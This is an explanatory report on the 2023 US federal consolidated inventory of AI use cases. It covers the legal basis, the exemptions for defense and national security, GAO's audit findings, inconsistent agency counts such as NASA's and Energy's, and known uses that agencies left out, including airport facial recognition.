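# The 2023 US Federal Inventory of AI Uses and What It Left Out

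## What was the 2023 inventory, and which AI uses were exempt from it?

The 2023 federal AI inventory lists the uses of artificial intelligence that civilian agencies of the US government had disclosed by that year. The government posted it on AI.gov in October 2023 as one downloadable file of 710 entries. Each entry describes an AI use case, a particular task for which an agency uses or plans to use AI. Until then, agencies had published separate lists, called agency inventories, on their own websites. This file was the first to combine them and is called the consolidated inventory.

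The exact release date is uncertain. FedScoop's *U.S. government discloses more than 700 AI use cases* describes President Biden's executive order on AI as still to come, so the inventory was online before he signed the order on October 30. Digital Government Hub's catalogue entry, *Government Uses of AI Repository* (2023), gives September 1, 2023, as the date the attachment was last updated, but the government could well have posted the file weeks after that.

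### The duty behind the list

The inventory requirement comes from Section 5 of the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), which President Trump signed on December 3, 2020. The order gave the CIO Council, a body of federal chief information officers led by officials of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), 60 days to publish criteria and a format. Each agency then had 180 days to prepare an inventory of its "non-classified and non-sensitive use cases of AI", including planned ones, and had to repeat this every year. An agency had to share its finished list with other agencies within 60 days and publish it within 120, as far as that was practicable and lawful.

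Agencies also had to use the exercise to review the AI they already had in operation. The order contains nine principles, under which government AI must be:

- lawful and respectful of the nation's values
- purposeful and performance-driven
- accurate, reliable and effective
- safe, secure and resilient
- understandable
- responsible and traceable
- regularly monitored
- transparent
- accountable

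If a use conflicted with the order, the agency had 120 days to write a plan to correct or retire it. The agency then had to "strive" to carry out the plan within another 180 days, resources permitting.

There is little public record of this review. Many agencies did not reply when reporters asked about it for FedScoop's August 2023 investigation, *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that's a problem*. The Labor Department, the Agriculture Department and the US Agency for International Development said that none of their uses conflicted with the order. A State Department spokesperson mentioned "necessary adjustments or retirements" but did not say which uses might need them.

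Congress wrote the inventory into law in the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022, two years after the order. Section 7225, printed in the U.S. Code's *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*, requires the OMB director to have agency heads prepare, share and publish inventories. The requirement began within 60 days of enactment and lasts five years, until early 2028. Unlike the order, the section does not require a review against the nine principles.

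Neither the order nor section 7225 requires a single government-wide list. The only inventories the order provides for are the agencies' own, and Congress merely "encouraged" the director to have a central public directory set up. But Lynne Parker, a former White House official who worked on the order, told FedScoop that having the use cases in one place was "the whole point", because agencies could then learn from each other.

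### Who wrote the guidance, and when

If everyone had met the order's deadlines, the first public lists would have appeared by late November 2021. The CIO Council issued its guidance in October 2021, about eight months late. It gave agencies until March 22, 2022 to exchange their first inventories on an internal government website, and agencies began to publish them in June 2022. Some agencies took far longer, including the Education Department, which told FedScoop that it completed its first inventory in February 2023.

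The council issued revised guidance in January 2023, according to GovCDOIQ's *Guidance for Creating Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases per EO 13960*. This version had no public deadline for submitting that year's lists. According to Parker's statement to a Senate committee (*Testimony of Lynne E. Parker*, 2023), twenty departments and agencies had catalogued their uses by May 10, 2023. The consolidated file followed in October.

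The 2023 inventory predates the rules that many readers now associate with federal AI inventories. The CIO Council issued both versions of the inventory guidance, and neither was an OMB memorandum, the usual instrument for binding agencies on management questions. OMB published its first draft memorandum on agencies' own use of AI on November 1, 2023, when the consolidated file was already online. It issued the final version on March 28, 2024, together with a reply to public comments, OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). OMB took over writing the inventory instructions in August 2024, with its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024).

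### What counted as AI, and what agencies had to report

The order has no definition of AI of its own. It adopts, "as a reference point", section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, set out that definition in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It has five parts, and a system or technique needs to fit only one of them:

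- a system that can work in changing conditions nobody can predict, with little human supervision, or that learns from experience and gets better with more data
- a system that solves tasks requiring humanlike perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action
- a system designed to think or act like a human, neural networks included
- a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or a robot that pursues goals
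- a set of techniques, machine learning among them, designed to approximate a cognitive task

This definition is broad. It includes planning, which plenty of old scheduling software does. GAO describes rule-based programs, such as tax preparation software, as a first wave of AI, and it found several competing definitions in use across the government. In practice, an official at each agency had to decide what counted as AI. Ben Winters, an attorney at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, told FedScoop that this official had "carte blanche".

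According to GAO, the 2021 guidance required several fields for each use case, including the life-cycle stage and whether the agency could release the entry to the public. The options for the stage included "planned" and three lengths of time in production. The least detailed inventories, such as the State Department's, gave only a name, a summary and the responsible office. The consolidated file also includes the AI technique and the stage of development where agencies supplied them. It omits whether a contractor or agency staff built the system, although some agency inventories had included this. The council did not request costs, but the Education Department volunteered them for its one entry.

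### The exemptions

An agency could leave a use out of its inventory on any of seven grounds. Section 7225 of the 2022 statute has fewer.

| Exempt from the order's inventory | Reason stated in the order | Section 7225 of the 2022 statute |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | It adopted its own AI principles in February 2020 | Exempt |
| Agencies and components wholly within the intelligence community | Intelligence agencies have had their own principles and ethics framework since July 2020 | Exempt, through a separate section of the act |
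| AI in defense or national security systems, at any agency | Other guidelines apply | No exemption from listing; agencies may keep protected information out of public view |
| Independent regulatory agencies | None | Covered |
| Classified or sensitive uses | Protection of privacy, law enforcement, national security and other protected information | No exemption from listing; agencies may keep protected information out of public view |
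| Research and development | None, though the principles "should inform" work on future applications | No exemption |
| AI embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors and map navigation | None, though their use must still comply with the law | No exemption |

The White House justified exempting defense and intelligence by pointing out that the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had already adopted ethical principles for AI. That is a reason not to impose a second set of principles on them, but it doesn't explain why they shouldn't have to list the AI they use, since the principles don't include such a list.

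Congress has given independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, some independence from the president. One of the 23 large civilian agencies that GAO reviewed was exempt from the inventory, evidently the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the only independent regulator in the group. The statute defines "agency" more broadly and includes such regulators.

On paper, Congress had narrowed the exemptions ten months before the consolidated file appeared. But the council's January 2023 guidance kept the order's exclusions for sensitive uses, national security systems and common commercial products, and the 2023 inventory followed these older, looser rules. OMB later accepted part of the stricter reading. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB acknowledged that "statutory obligations" prevented agencies from omitting commercial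 products entirely. It still excludes national security systems and most basic and applied research, so it evidently does not read the statute as forbidding every exemption that section 7225 does not mention.

The order exempted research and development but required agencies to list planned uses, and a system on its way into service is often both. The order offers no test for telling the two apart. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, left out several uses that a July 2022 presentation for its homeland security office had covered. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the activities were "still in development", but a tool that an agency is building and intends to use looks very much like a planned use.

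### Withholding in practice: the Transportation Department

The Transportation Department redacted many of the use cases in its inventory, FedScoop reported. Under the order, a use too sensitive to disclose should not have been in the inventory at all. But the order separately limited publication to what was practicable and lawful, so an agency could list a use and redact its description. The order did not require the agency to state which ground for withholding applied.

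Redacting an entry still reveals more than omitting it, because the public and Congress can see that there is something to ask about. They have no such sign of a use that an official judged sensitive at the outset and therefore never listed.

The same department also deleted an entry and called it an error after reporters asked about it. The entry had listed the air traffic organization of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), one of the department's sub-agencies, as using "ChatGPT in code writing assistance". The FAA denied using the chatbot in any of its systems, according to FedScoop's *FAA says it does not use ChatGPT in any systems*. Outsiders could not check whether the original entry or the correction was right, and there seems to have been no standard procedure for withdrawing an entry.

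### The Pentagon's own inventory

The Defense Department was exempt from the 2023 inventory, but Congress had already required a separate one for its AI. In December 2020, Congress directed the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to list all the department's AI activities, with the funding and industry partners of each. The center delivered a first version in April 2021, which GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examined.

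The inventory contained 685 project and budget-line accounts that included AI-related work. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) counts 215 for the Navy, 80 for the Air Force, 33 for the Marine Corps and about 125 for other defense organizations, which leaves roughly 232 for the Army. Relatively few were purchases of finished systems. About 39 of the Navy's projects used procurement money, as did only eight in the other defense organizations.

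The center told Congress that the inventory was not comprehensive. It left out all classified activities and everything paid for from operations and maintenance accounts, including the center's own operating budget. The stated reason was that staff had not yet fully converted the relevant budget documents into machine-readable data. Nobody could estimate how many activities were missing. GAO also surveyed 39 organizations across the department and found no consistent definition of AI or method of tracking it. GAO recommended a roadmap for completing the inventory, and the department agreed.

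The Pentagon's 685 is not comparable to the civilian 710 because the Pentagon counted budget accounts, and one account might fund several uses or only part of one. It counted this way so that Congress and defense managers could track spending and avoid duplication. The Pentagon's inventory went to congressional committees under a marking that restricts circulation. GAO had to remove details of the counting method from its public report because the department considered them sensitive.

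### Secrecy and its limits

OMB sought comments on its draft memorandum in late 2023 and received 208 submissions, a number of which criticized the exemption for national security systems. Commenters feared that an agency could exempt a system with only a trivial national security purpose, and so shield AI used in law enforcement or immigration. They also asked about systems that civilian and intelligence agencies share. Some wanted the exemptions for defense and intelligence removed. Others objected to disclosure, arguing that public inventories could help hostile actors.

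OMB left the exemptions unchanged and defended them mainly on legal grounds. Biden's October 2023 order barred it from covering national security systems, and Congress had exempted the Defense Department from the inventory and the intelligence agencies from the whole act. OMB added that federal law "defines and limits" which systems qualify as national security systems, and that those systems face their own strict security controls.

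This is a convincing account of OMB's powers but a weaker answer to the critics, especially for the 2023 inventory. The 2020 order exempts AI used in a national security system "in whole or in part", and a system can qualify either under the statutory definition or "as determined by the agency". An agency can therefore go beyond the legal limits on which OMB relied.

Security is a good reason to withhold particular entries, since a public description of how an agency detects intrusions, for example, could help an intruder. But agencies could already withhold such entries one at a time, and civilian agencies with sensitive work did so. Exempting a whole department also hides routine uses that would not help an attacker. The Pentagon's 685 accounts were all unclassified, which suggests that it could have published a partial list. The case for a blanket exemption is stronger for intelligence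 agencies, since even the existence of a use may reveal a capability.

OMB's reply to the critics also relied on a document that did not yet exist. Biden's 2023 order had left national security systems to a separate memorandum, which he issued on October 24, 2024, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. A framework published with the memorandum prohibited certain AI uses and required extra safeguards for others that it classed as high-impact. It also required agencies to compile yearly inventories of those high-impact uses for officials inside the government, but did not require them to publish the inventories.

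That duty ended on June 5, 2026, when President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". Trump complained that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum has no equivalent of the old framework. The memorandum does order a new governance policy for AI in national security systems, which must include reporting requirements and match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". Those rules include an annual inventory, so the new policy could bring back a non-public one. The policy was due by September 3, 2026.

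## What did the list of about 700 uses show, and how reliable was it?

The consolidated file has ten columns for its 710 entries. Six only identify the entry, by reference number, title, department, department code, agency and office. The other four give a summary, the development stage, the AI techniques and a link to any public source code. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) compared the file with those of the next two years in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*.

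The inventory has no columns for the data a system uses, test results, or whether the system's output could affect someone's rights or safety. It also came without a data dictionary, which would define each field and specify when an agency must fill it in. Readers therefore can't tell whether an empty cell means the agency skipped a required answer or didn't have to give one.

### The range of uses and agencies

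The government chose five examples for its AI.gov page on federal AI, *The Government is Using AI to Better Serve the Public* (2023). Four of them give an idea of the range:

- The Patent and Trademark Office uses AI to help examiners find earlier inventions that resemble a new application.
- The Energy Department models soil moisture with machine learning, which helps to forecast droughts and floods.
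- The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) sorts veterans' written comments by topic.
- The Social Security Administration speeds up some disability decisions by having AI find medical evidence that meets its requirements.

The last of these can directly affect whether a person gets an income, unlike the soil model. But the file has the same ten columns for both, so readers have to work out from the summaries which uses matter most to the public.

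FedScoop found that the Departments of Energy and Health and Human Services (HHS) each disclosed more than 150 uses, so together they account for over 40% of the entries.

Published counts of participating agencies differ. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 21 agencies that submitted uses in 2023. Thirteen were large, with more than 15,000 employees, and eight were midsize. But FedScoop's *Policy experts see missing pieces in agencies' AI use case disclosures* reports that AI.gov listed 27.

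Much of the difference probably arose because an agency could appear on AI.gov without having any AI to report. In January 2023, three of the agencies listed there had reported zero uses, according to NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Its Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2023). Such agencies would have no rows in the file. Some inventories may also have been left out of the file.

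### Missing entries and empty cells

FedScoop compared the government's file with its own combined dataset of the agency inventories. The file seemed to be missing more than 20 uses that Energy, HHS, the State Department and the National Archives had disclosed. It also included at least one use that the State Department had told reporters it had discontinued. OMB did not answer FedScoop's questions about the discrepancies.

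Empty cells are a bigger problem than the twenty or so missing entries, which would change the total by only about 3%. Nearly 400 entries had no information about the AI technique. Das and colleagues later got a similar result, finding that 44.4% of entries named a technique, which leaves about 395 that did not. When agencies did fill in this field, they used their own words, with some naming a specific method, such as regression, and others writing "Artificial Intelligence Unknown".

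Hundreds of entries also lacked a development stage. Because the inventory combines planned uses with working ones, the file doesn't show how many of the 710 systems were in use. Filling in the blanks would not have fully solved this, because agencies described the stage in their own words, and one might have used "pilot" for what another called "development".

Agencies were not responsible for every gap. The consolidated file omits contractor details, for example, even though the CIO Council's updated guidance required agencies to report them. Ben Winters of EPIC told FedScoop that a contract number or company name would have made the list more valuable as a "fiscal accountability tool". With a contract number, a reader could have looked up what the government bought.

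Lynne Parker, who had worked on the 2020 order, said the total was on the "low end" of what she had expected. This is an informed guess rather than a measurement, but she knew what the order was meant to capture. She still called the single file "super important" because it showed the variety of uses.

The breadth of uses in the inventories influenced OMB's draft memorandum, according to Conrad Stosz, who directed AI policy in the office of the federal chief information officer. He said in FedScoop's *Inventories to be 'more central part' of understanding how agencies use AI* that this breadth had shown that policy "can't really treat them all in exactly the same way". Titles and summaries are enough to support that conclusion, but not to count the systems in operation or compare one agency with another.

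### GAO's audit of the previous year's inventories

GAO's December 2023 audit is the most thorough check of the early inventories, but it did not examine the October file. The auditors studied 23 large civilian agencies' public inventories and their fiscal year 2022 submissions to OMB, which included uses the agencies did not intend to publish.

GAO compared each inventory with the council's 2021 guidance, ran electronic tests for errors such as missing data and duplicates, and got written answers from agency officials. These checks can reveal defects in the entries agencies submitted, but not how much AI the agencies left out.

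Twenty of the 23 agencies reported a total of 1,241 uses. The Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Small Business Administration reported having none, as did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which was exempt anyway. GAO found these problems in the entries:

| Problem | Extent |
|---|---|
| No life-cycle stage | 346 uses |
| A stage that was not among the template's options | 151 uses, at nine agencies |
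| Research and development, which agencies should have excluded | 277 uses, at nine agencies |
| Required information missing | 13 agencies |
| Duplicate names | Four agencies |
| Entries that were not AI | Two agencies; the State Department removed 15 |

Only five inventories had complete information for every entry. They came from the Education Department, the Justice Department, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Personnel Management and the Social Security Administration. None of the five listed more than six uses, and together they listed 19. The other inventories, which each had at least one of these defects, held more than 98% of the 1,241 uses. GAO's test also did not check whether an inventory listed all of an agency's uses, and the Education Department passed it with a single entry.

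The total number of uses is a poor measure of how much AI was in operation. Agencies reported 228 uses as in production and 516 as planned. GAO wrote in its summary that "most" uses were in the planning phase, which is true only among entries with a valid stage. Planned uses made up 42% of all entries, and another 40% had no stage or an invalid one.

Some agencies blamed staff errors, and others said they had read the council's instructions differently. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) said it had included research by mistake. The State Department had included research projects on purpose because it expected them to be used later. VA officials said that the template's stages did not fit their systems and that it had no "other" option. In one case VA had entered "FDA approved", which shows that a regulator has cleared a product but not whether VA hospitals use it.

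VA had a fair complaint about the template, and the State Department's reasoning is understandable, since the order excluded research but included planned uses. The auditors may also have had trouble telling the two apart. The Department of Energy's *DOE Agency Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2022) includes an Idaho National Laboratory project whose summary begins "This research will develop a digital twin", meaning a detailed computer model of a machine. Yet Energy is not among the nine agencies where GAO found research entries. The figure of 277 therefore depends on what the auditors counted as research, and a stricter reading might have raised it.

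These findings do not necessarily apply to the October 2023 file, since agencies had received revised guidance and compiled new inventories by then. But the blanks that FedScoop found suggest that many of the same weaknesses persisted. In March 2024, Homeland Security gave GAO its 2023 inventory to show that it had corrected its data as GAO had recommended, but GAO found that gaps remained.

### Why GAO's 353 undisclosed uses were not all secret

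GAO divided the 1,241 uses into 888 that were public and 353 that were "sensitive or not disclosed to the public". Agencies were not necessarily hiding all 353, because GAO counted a use as public only if the agency had explicitly marked it as releasable. If the agency had left the question blank, GAO counted the use as undisclosed.

The form may have led officials to leave answers blank. Energy's version included the question "Should this use case be withheld from the public inventory?" and a request for an explanation if the answer was yes. An official with nothing to withhold could easily have skipped both.

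According to GAO, Energy had 117 uses, none of them public. But Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and the student Xianli Fu searched the web for inventories missing from AI.gov and found that Energy had published an inventory of 117 uses (*Cataloging the use of AI/ML Tools in the Federal Government*, 2023). If these are the same 117 uses, as the matching number suggests, a third of the uses GAO counted as undisclosed were already online.

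The figure of 888 is unreliable in the opposite direction, because it counts uses that agencies were willing to release, whether or not they had released them. GAO classified 375 of NASA's uses as public, but the NASA Office of Inspector General found only 351 published uses in January 2023 across all 13 agencies that had reported any. GAO classified 30 of USAID's uses as public, but USAID was one of the three agencies with no uses on AI.gov that January.

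GAO's 888 public uses and the file's 710 entries come from different reporting years and cover different sets of agencies, and only the 710 are entries that people could read. The difference therefore does not mean that the government withdrew 178 uses from view.

### NASA's changing totals

NASA's figures show how misleading the counts can be. Its September 2022 plan for carrying out the order put its use cases at "almost 75" (NASA, 2022). GAO's figure for the same fiscal year is 390. After the audit, FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are 'not fully comprehensive and accurate,' GAO reports* reported that the consolidated file had only 33 NASA entries. NASA then disclosed 18 uses for 2024 and 425 for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

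| Count | NASA uses | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's plan, September 2022 | Almost 75 | The agency's own tally |
| GAO, fiscal 2022 | 390 | The submission to OMB, including some research |
| Coglianese and Fu, August 2023 | 60 | An inventory that NASA had published but AI.gov had not listed |
| Consolidated file, October 2023 | 33 | NASA's entries in the government-wide list |
| 2024 inventory | 18 | Published uses |
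| 2025 inventory | 425 | Published uses, including research |

The number of AI uses NASA reported fell by more than nine-tenths within about a year and later rose more than twentyfold. The 2025 increase, at least, did not reflect a major change in the agency's strategy or actual use of AI, NASA spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop. She attributed it to changed reporting requirements and feedback on the 2024 submissions, and said the new inventory included research uses that NASA had not reported before.

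Her explanation leaves out the first inventory. GAO had found research entries in NASA's submission for fiscal 2022, so NASA seems to have reported research to OMB that year, stopped, and later started again.

The reasons for the earlier fall can only be inferred. NASA may have removed the research entries because the guidance excluded them, but that would explain at most part of the fall. GAO found 277 research entries at nine agencies combined. Even if all of them had been NASA's, removing them would have left 113 uses, far more than 33.

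NASA's *AI Inventory* page for 2024 says that many of the activities submitted were "in formulation or still in development", while the published list covers projects where NASA is "currently using AI tools" developed in-house. According to the same page, NASA followed a similar process in 2023. If the 2023 list had the same scope, it omitted planned uses, which the order required agencies to include, and probably purchased tools as well. NASA's published list would then have been much shorter than its submission to OMB, and GAO's 390 and the file's 33 would have been counts of different things.

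This is the most plausible account, but it relies on a description of the following year's list and doesn't explain the further drop from 33 to 18. NASA's *AI Inventory* page for 2026 describes the scope differently, as projects that use AI "to do research into and creating tools and models for public benefit", which fits Dooren's explanation of the 2025 increase.

Some of the variation may come from how NASA collected the information. In May 2023, the NASA Office of Inspector General reported that the agency had three different definitions of AI. Employees told the auditors that they had reported AI according to their own understanding of the term. NASA usually managed AI as part of larger projects and did not track it separately, so to compile an inventory it had to ask AI users individually and check their replies by hand. The total therefore depended partly on who replied and what they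 thought AI was. The inspector general recommended a single definition for the inventory, and NASA's managers agreed at least in part with the recommendations.

NASA was probably not unusual in this. Stosz told FedScoop that large departments had mostly compiled the inventories for their smaller components, using similar requests for information.

### Energy's fourfold increase

The Energy Department's 2023 inventory was roughly four times as large as its previous one. The department told FedScoop that "enhanced" White House guidance had allowed it to compile a more comprehensive list. FedScoop later reported that the department attributed the increase specifically to a clarification of what counted as research and development.

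The new inventory seems to have included very few, if any, of the previous year's uses. Energy had therefore replaced its list almost entirely, so the increase does not measure how fast the department was adopting AI. Some of the earlier projects may have ended, and others may have fallen outside the clarified rules, but readers cannot tell which without an explanation for each entry.

The size of the fourfold increase in Energy's uses depends on which earlier list is the starting point. Coglianese and Fu found 45 Energy uses on AI.gov, besides the 117 in the department's other inventory. Four times 45 is 180, which fits with the "more than 150" Energy entries in the consolidated file. Four times 117 is 468, which would leave too little room in a file of 710 for HHS's 163 uses and those of 19 other agencies. So the fourfold increase seems to start from the smaller list. Measured against the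 117 uses that GAO counted, the increase would be only about 50 percent.

The Energy Department's total fell again in 2024, to roughly 80, then rose to 340 in 2025. The department supplied more than a fifth of the entries in the October 2023 file, and its list had just changed almost completely.

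## Which agencies and known uses were missing, and why?

Many federal agencies had published no inventory a year before the consolidated file appeared. The main evidence comes from *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), by the Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho. They searched for inventories in October and November 2022 and released their first results that December in a Stanford HAI white paper, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. Their study covered three AI laws with a total of 45 requirements, and they could not confirm that the government had carried out most of these.

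### How many agencies had no inventory

The researchers started with 278 agencies and sub-agencies from a government sourcebook. They removed defunct bodies and the defense, intelligence and independent regulatory agencies that the order exempts, which left 220. They looked for each one's inventory at the web address the CIO Council had recommended, through Google and the agency's own search engine, and on AI.gov. They acknowledge that they may have missed some inventories, though one that is this hard to find is of little use to the public.

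The share without an inventory depends on which agencies are in the group:

| Group | No inventory | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies and sub-agencies, counted separately | 168 | 220 | 76% |
| All parent agencies | 61 | 78 | 78% |
| Agencies and sub-agencies with more than 400 employees | 78 | 125 | 62% |
| Parent agencies with more than 400 employees | 21 | 37 | 57% |
| Large agencies and sub-agencies with known AI uses | 23 | 49 | 47% |
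| Large parent agencies with known AI uses | 11 | 23 | 48% |

The researchers credited a sub-agency with an inventory if it had posted its own, even an empty one, or if its parent agency's list included at least one of its uses. Few sub-agencies posted their own, so those with no AI to report usually counted as missing. The Justice Department's list, for example, included uses from the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. The department's 12 other sub-agencies counted as missing, although some may not have used any AI.

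The figures for all agencies probably overstate non-compliance for another reason. An OMB spokesperson said in August 2023 that this was "the first year small agencies have been required to join this process", according to FedScoop's *OMB acknowledges issues with process for inventorying AI use cases*. The order makes no exception for small agencies, but if OMB had not yet asked them for inventories, many of the 168 agencies had little reason to think they were late in 2022.

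Agencies with known AI uses are the strongest test because they can't easily explain a missing list by saying they had nothing to include. The researchers identified these agencies from a 2020 report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedures. The report's team, which included Ho, searched for AI at 142 large agencies between January and August 2019. The team counted only machine learning, which is narrower than the order's definition of AI, so it probably missed some agencies that used AI.

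Even this test is imperfect, because the census included tools that agencies were only considering, and agencies may have abandoned some tools by 2022. Lawrence and colleagues therefore rechecked the 23 large parent agencies. They were unsure whether two agencies without inventories, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the International Trade Commission, had any AI in use. Excluding those two, 9 of the remaining 21 agencies (43%) still had no inventory.

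The paper's text gives 11 as the number of these 23 agencies that had published an inventory, but its table gives 11 as the number that had not. The table is evidently right, because the paper's agency-by-agency list shows 12 with an inventory and 11 without. One of the 11 without is the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which had published a statement that it had no relevant AI uses. The researchers counted it as missing because they had strong evidence that it had some.

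Compliance was better among the large agencies that work most closely with OMB. Of the 22 non-exempt agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, a 1990 law on financial management, 17 had published an inventory or a statement that they had no AI uses. The five that had not included the Treasury, the Education Department and the General Services Administration. All three published something after the white paper came out.

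By October 2023, more of the large agencies with known AI uses had published inventories, Lawrence told FedScoop. But AI.gov still listed only 27 agencies, while the researchers had estimated that the requirement covered more than 70 parent agencies. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap because existing inventories could take months to appear on AI.gov. NASA, for example, had a public inventory for 2022 but seems to have been added only on August 16, 2023. GAO's audit also showed that a listed inventory could still be poor.

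### Known uses that were missing

Some agencies published inventories that left out AI they had described elsewhere. FedScoop found several such omissions in its August 2023 investigation of more than 20 large agencies, and the Stanford researchers had found others.

The Department of Homeland Security's 2022 inventory left out the Traveler Verification Service, which Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses to check travelers' identities by facial matching, though it listed other CBP uses. The system turns a live photo into a biometric template and compares it with templates made from pictures the government already has, such as passport and visa photos. CBP runs it at 238 airports for arrivals and 49 locations for departures, according to Biometric Update's *What are the different DHS agencies deploying biometrics at U.S. borders*.

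CBP had already disclosed the service publicly. Lawrence and colleagues note that the agency had a public website about it and had published six privacy impact assessments of its biometric entry and exit work. In February 2023, CBP announced a voluntary test in which airlines and ships would use the service in *Facial Comparison for APIS Compliance Test* (2023), a notice in the government's official journal.

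The exemptions for research and for common commercial products clearly don't fit a system that officers use at hundreds of airports. Homeland Security could have classed it as a sensitive law enforcement use or as part of a national security system, and the order gave agencies a lot of freedom to decide this. Either classification might make the omission lawful, but it is a weak reason to leave out the name of a program with its own website. The FBI had at least as good a claim to secrecy for its Threat Intake Processing System, which uses AI to prioritize tips, yet the Justice Department's inventory included it.

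**Facial recognition at airport security.** The inventory's only entry for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), another part of Homeland Security, was a COVID-19 risk assessment tool called Airport Hotspot Throughput. The inventory did not mention the agency's facial recognition program, which FedScoop called perhaps one of its most controversial uses of machine learning. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions about this.

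An exemption is an even less convincing explanation here, because the department was advertising the technology. Eric Hysen, its chief information officer, told a House subcommittee in September 2023 that TSA had started letting travelers at some airports check a bag, pass security and board with just a photo. He said this used "thoroughly tested AI powered algorithms" (hearing transcript, House Oversight Committee, *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?*, 2024). Even if TSA had regarded the program as a trial, it should have listed it, because agencies had to list planned uses too.

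Homeland Security later added facial comparison uses to its inventory. EPIC's *FedScoop: Homeland Security adds facial comparison, machine learning uses to AI inventory* (2023) is dated November 9, a few weeks after the consolidated file appeared. The department evidently decided it could disclose at least some facial comparison uses. Ben Winters of EPIC called the lack of promptness and completeness "concerning".

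**The housing department's chatbot.** HUD's claim to have no AI is harder to judge. The 2020 census identified a prototype chatbot at the department. That December, HUD reported that the Federal Housing Administration, its mortgage insurance arm, would add "AI chatbots" to the ways people could contact it. At the September 2023 hearing, Representative Gerald Connolly said HUD was using chatbots to communicate with the public, but he gave no source and may have been relying on the older reports.

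HUD could have treated the prototype as research, treated a purchased chatbot as a common commercial product, or dropped the idea. But the December 2020 report described a plan to serve the public, which looks more like a planned use than research. Lawrence and colleagues also cite a 2021 news report that HUD had rolled out an AI platform to detect fraud in grant spending. This is stronger evidence against HUD's claim than the chatbot because the platform was reportedly already in use. HUD did not respond to FedScoop.

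**The FAA's ChatGPT entry.** The Transportation Department deleted its entry about using ChatGPT for code writing after a reporter asked about it. In late July 2023, the FAA denied using the chatbot in any of its systems. According to FedScoop, the entry had said that the use had been in production for less than a year and that the air traffic organization had not used agency training in this work.

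The details make a simple mistake less likely, since somebody had answered several questions about this use. But the entry and the denial could both be true, because an employee might ask a chatbot for help with code without the agency building the chatbot into any system.

The exemption for common commercial products might have covered ChatGPT, but the FAA did not invoke it. Lawrence and colleagues doubt that the exemption is justified in such cases, because an agency's reliance on ChatGPT can matter a great deal depending on how staff use it. Hammond Pearce, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told FedScoop that his group had found buggy and insecure code in such models' output. He said it would be a concern if programmers used the code without proper testing, especially in safety-critical work.

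The Stanford researchers found two other publicly disclosed systems that were missing. The Internal Revenue Service uses machine learning in its Return Review Program to detect refund fraud and had published a privacy assessment of it, but neither the IRS nor the Treasury had an inventory in 2022. The Social Security Administration's inventory left out its anti-fraud analytics system, which was not yet fully in place. Both agencies had already disclosed that these systems exist, so their existence was not sensitive, although details of how they find fraud plausibly are.

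### Why agencies did not comply

There was probably no single cause, because an agency that publishes nothing has a different problem from one that omits a well-known system.

Neither the order nor the CIO Council's 2021 guidance said whether an agency without AI had to publish an empty inventory. HUD, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Science Foundation posted statements that they had no uses to report, but most agencies without an inventory posted nothing. In August 2023, OMB told FedScoop that agencies not using AI must post a statement saying so. If that had been the rule all along, agencies could easily have missed it. This ambiguity may account for many of the missing inventories, especially at small agencies, but it doesn't explain why Homeland Security left facial matching out of the inventory it published.

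The guidance also didn't specify how departments should report for their sub-agencies. Every inventory the Stanford team found came from a parent agency, except the one from NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. When a sub-agency is missing from a department's inventory, readers can't tell whether it had no AI or didn't answer the department's request.

The Energy Department's first inventory suggests that the second explanation was sometimes right. All 45 uses came from three offices, each of which listed one person as the contact for all its uses. Energy's fossil fuel office was not among them, though in 2020 it had boasted of "over 60 AI-enabled projects". Some of those projects may have been exempt research, but Lawrence and colleagues think it more plausible that only some offices had assigned somebody to the task. Of the Interior Department's 65 uses, 55 came from the US Geological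 Survey. Some of these were apparently joint projects with other Interior agencies that had reported nothing themselves.

The broad definition of AI made this worse, because staff had to decide case by case whether a system counted and whether an exemption applied. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration contributed 36 of the Commerce Department's 49 uses, many of them scientific, while other agencies disclosed very little. Conrad Stosz of the federal chief information officer's office told FedScoop that agencies had asked for clearer definitions and exclusions. But the definition can't explain the most prominent omissions, because facial recognition is AI under any reasonable reading of the order, and Hysen described it as AI to Congress.

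Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of capacity, meaning too few staff, too little expertise and weak leadership. They cite an estimate that less than 2% of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020, compared with 60% into industry. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, still had no official responsible for AI in August 2023, and the Selective Service System was still working on its first inventory.

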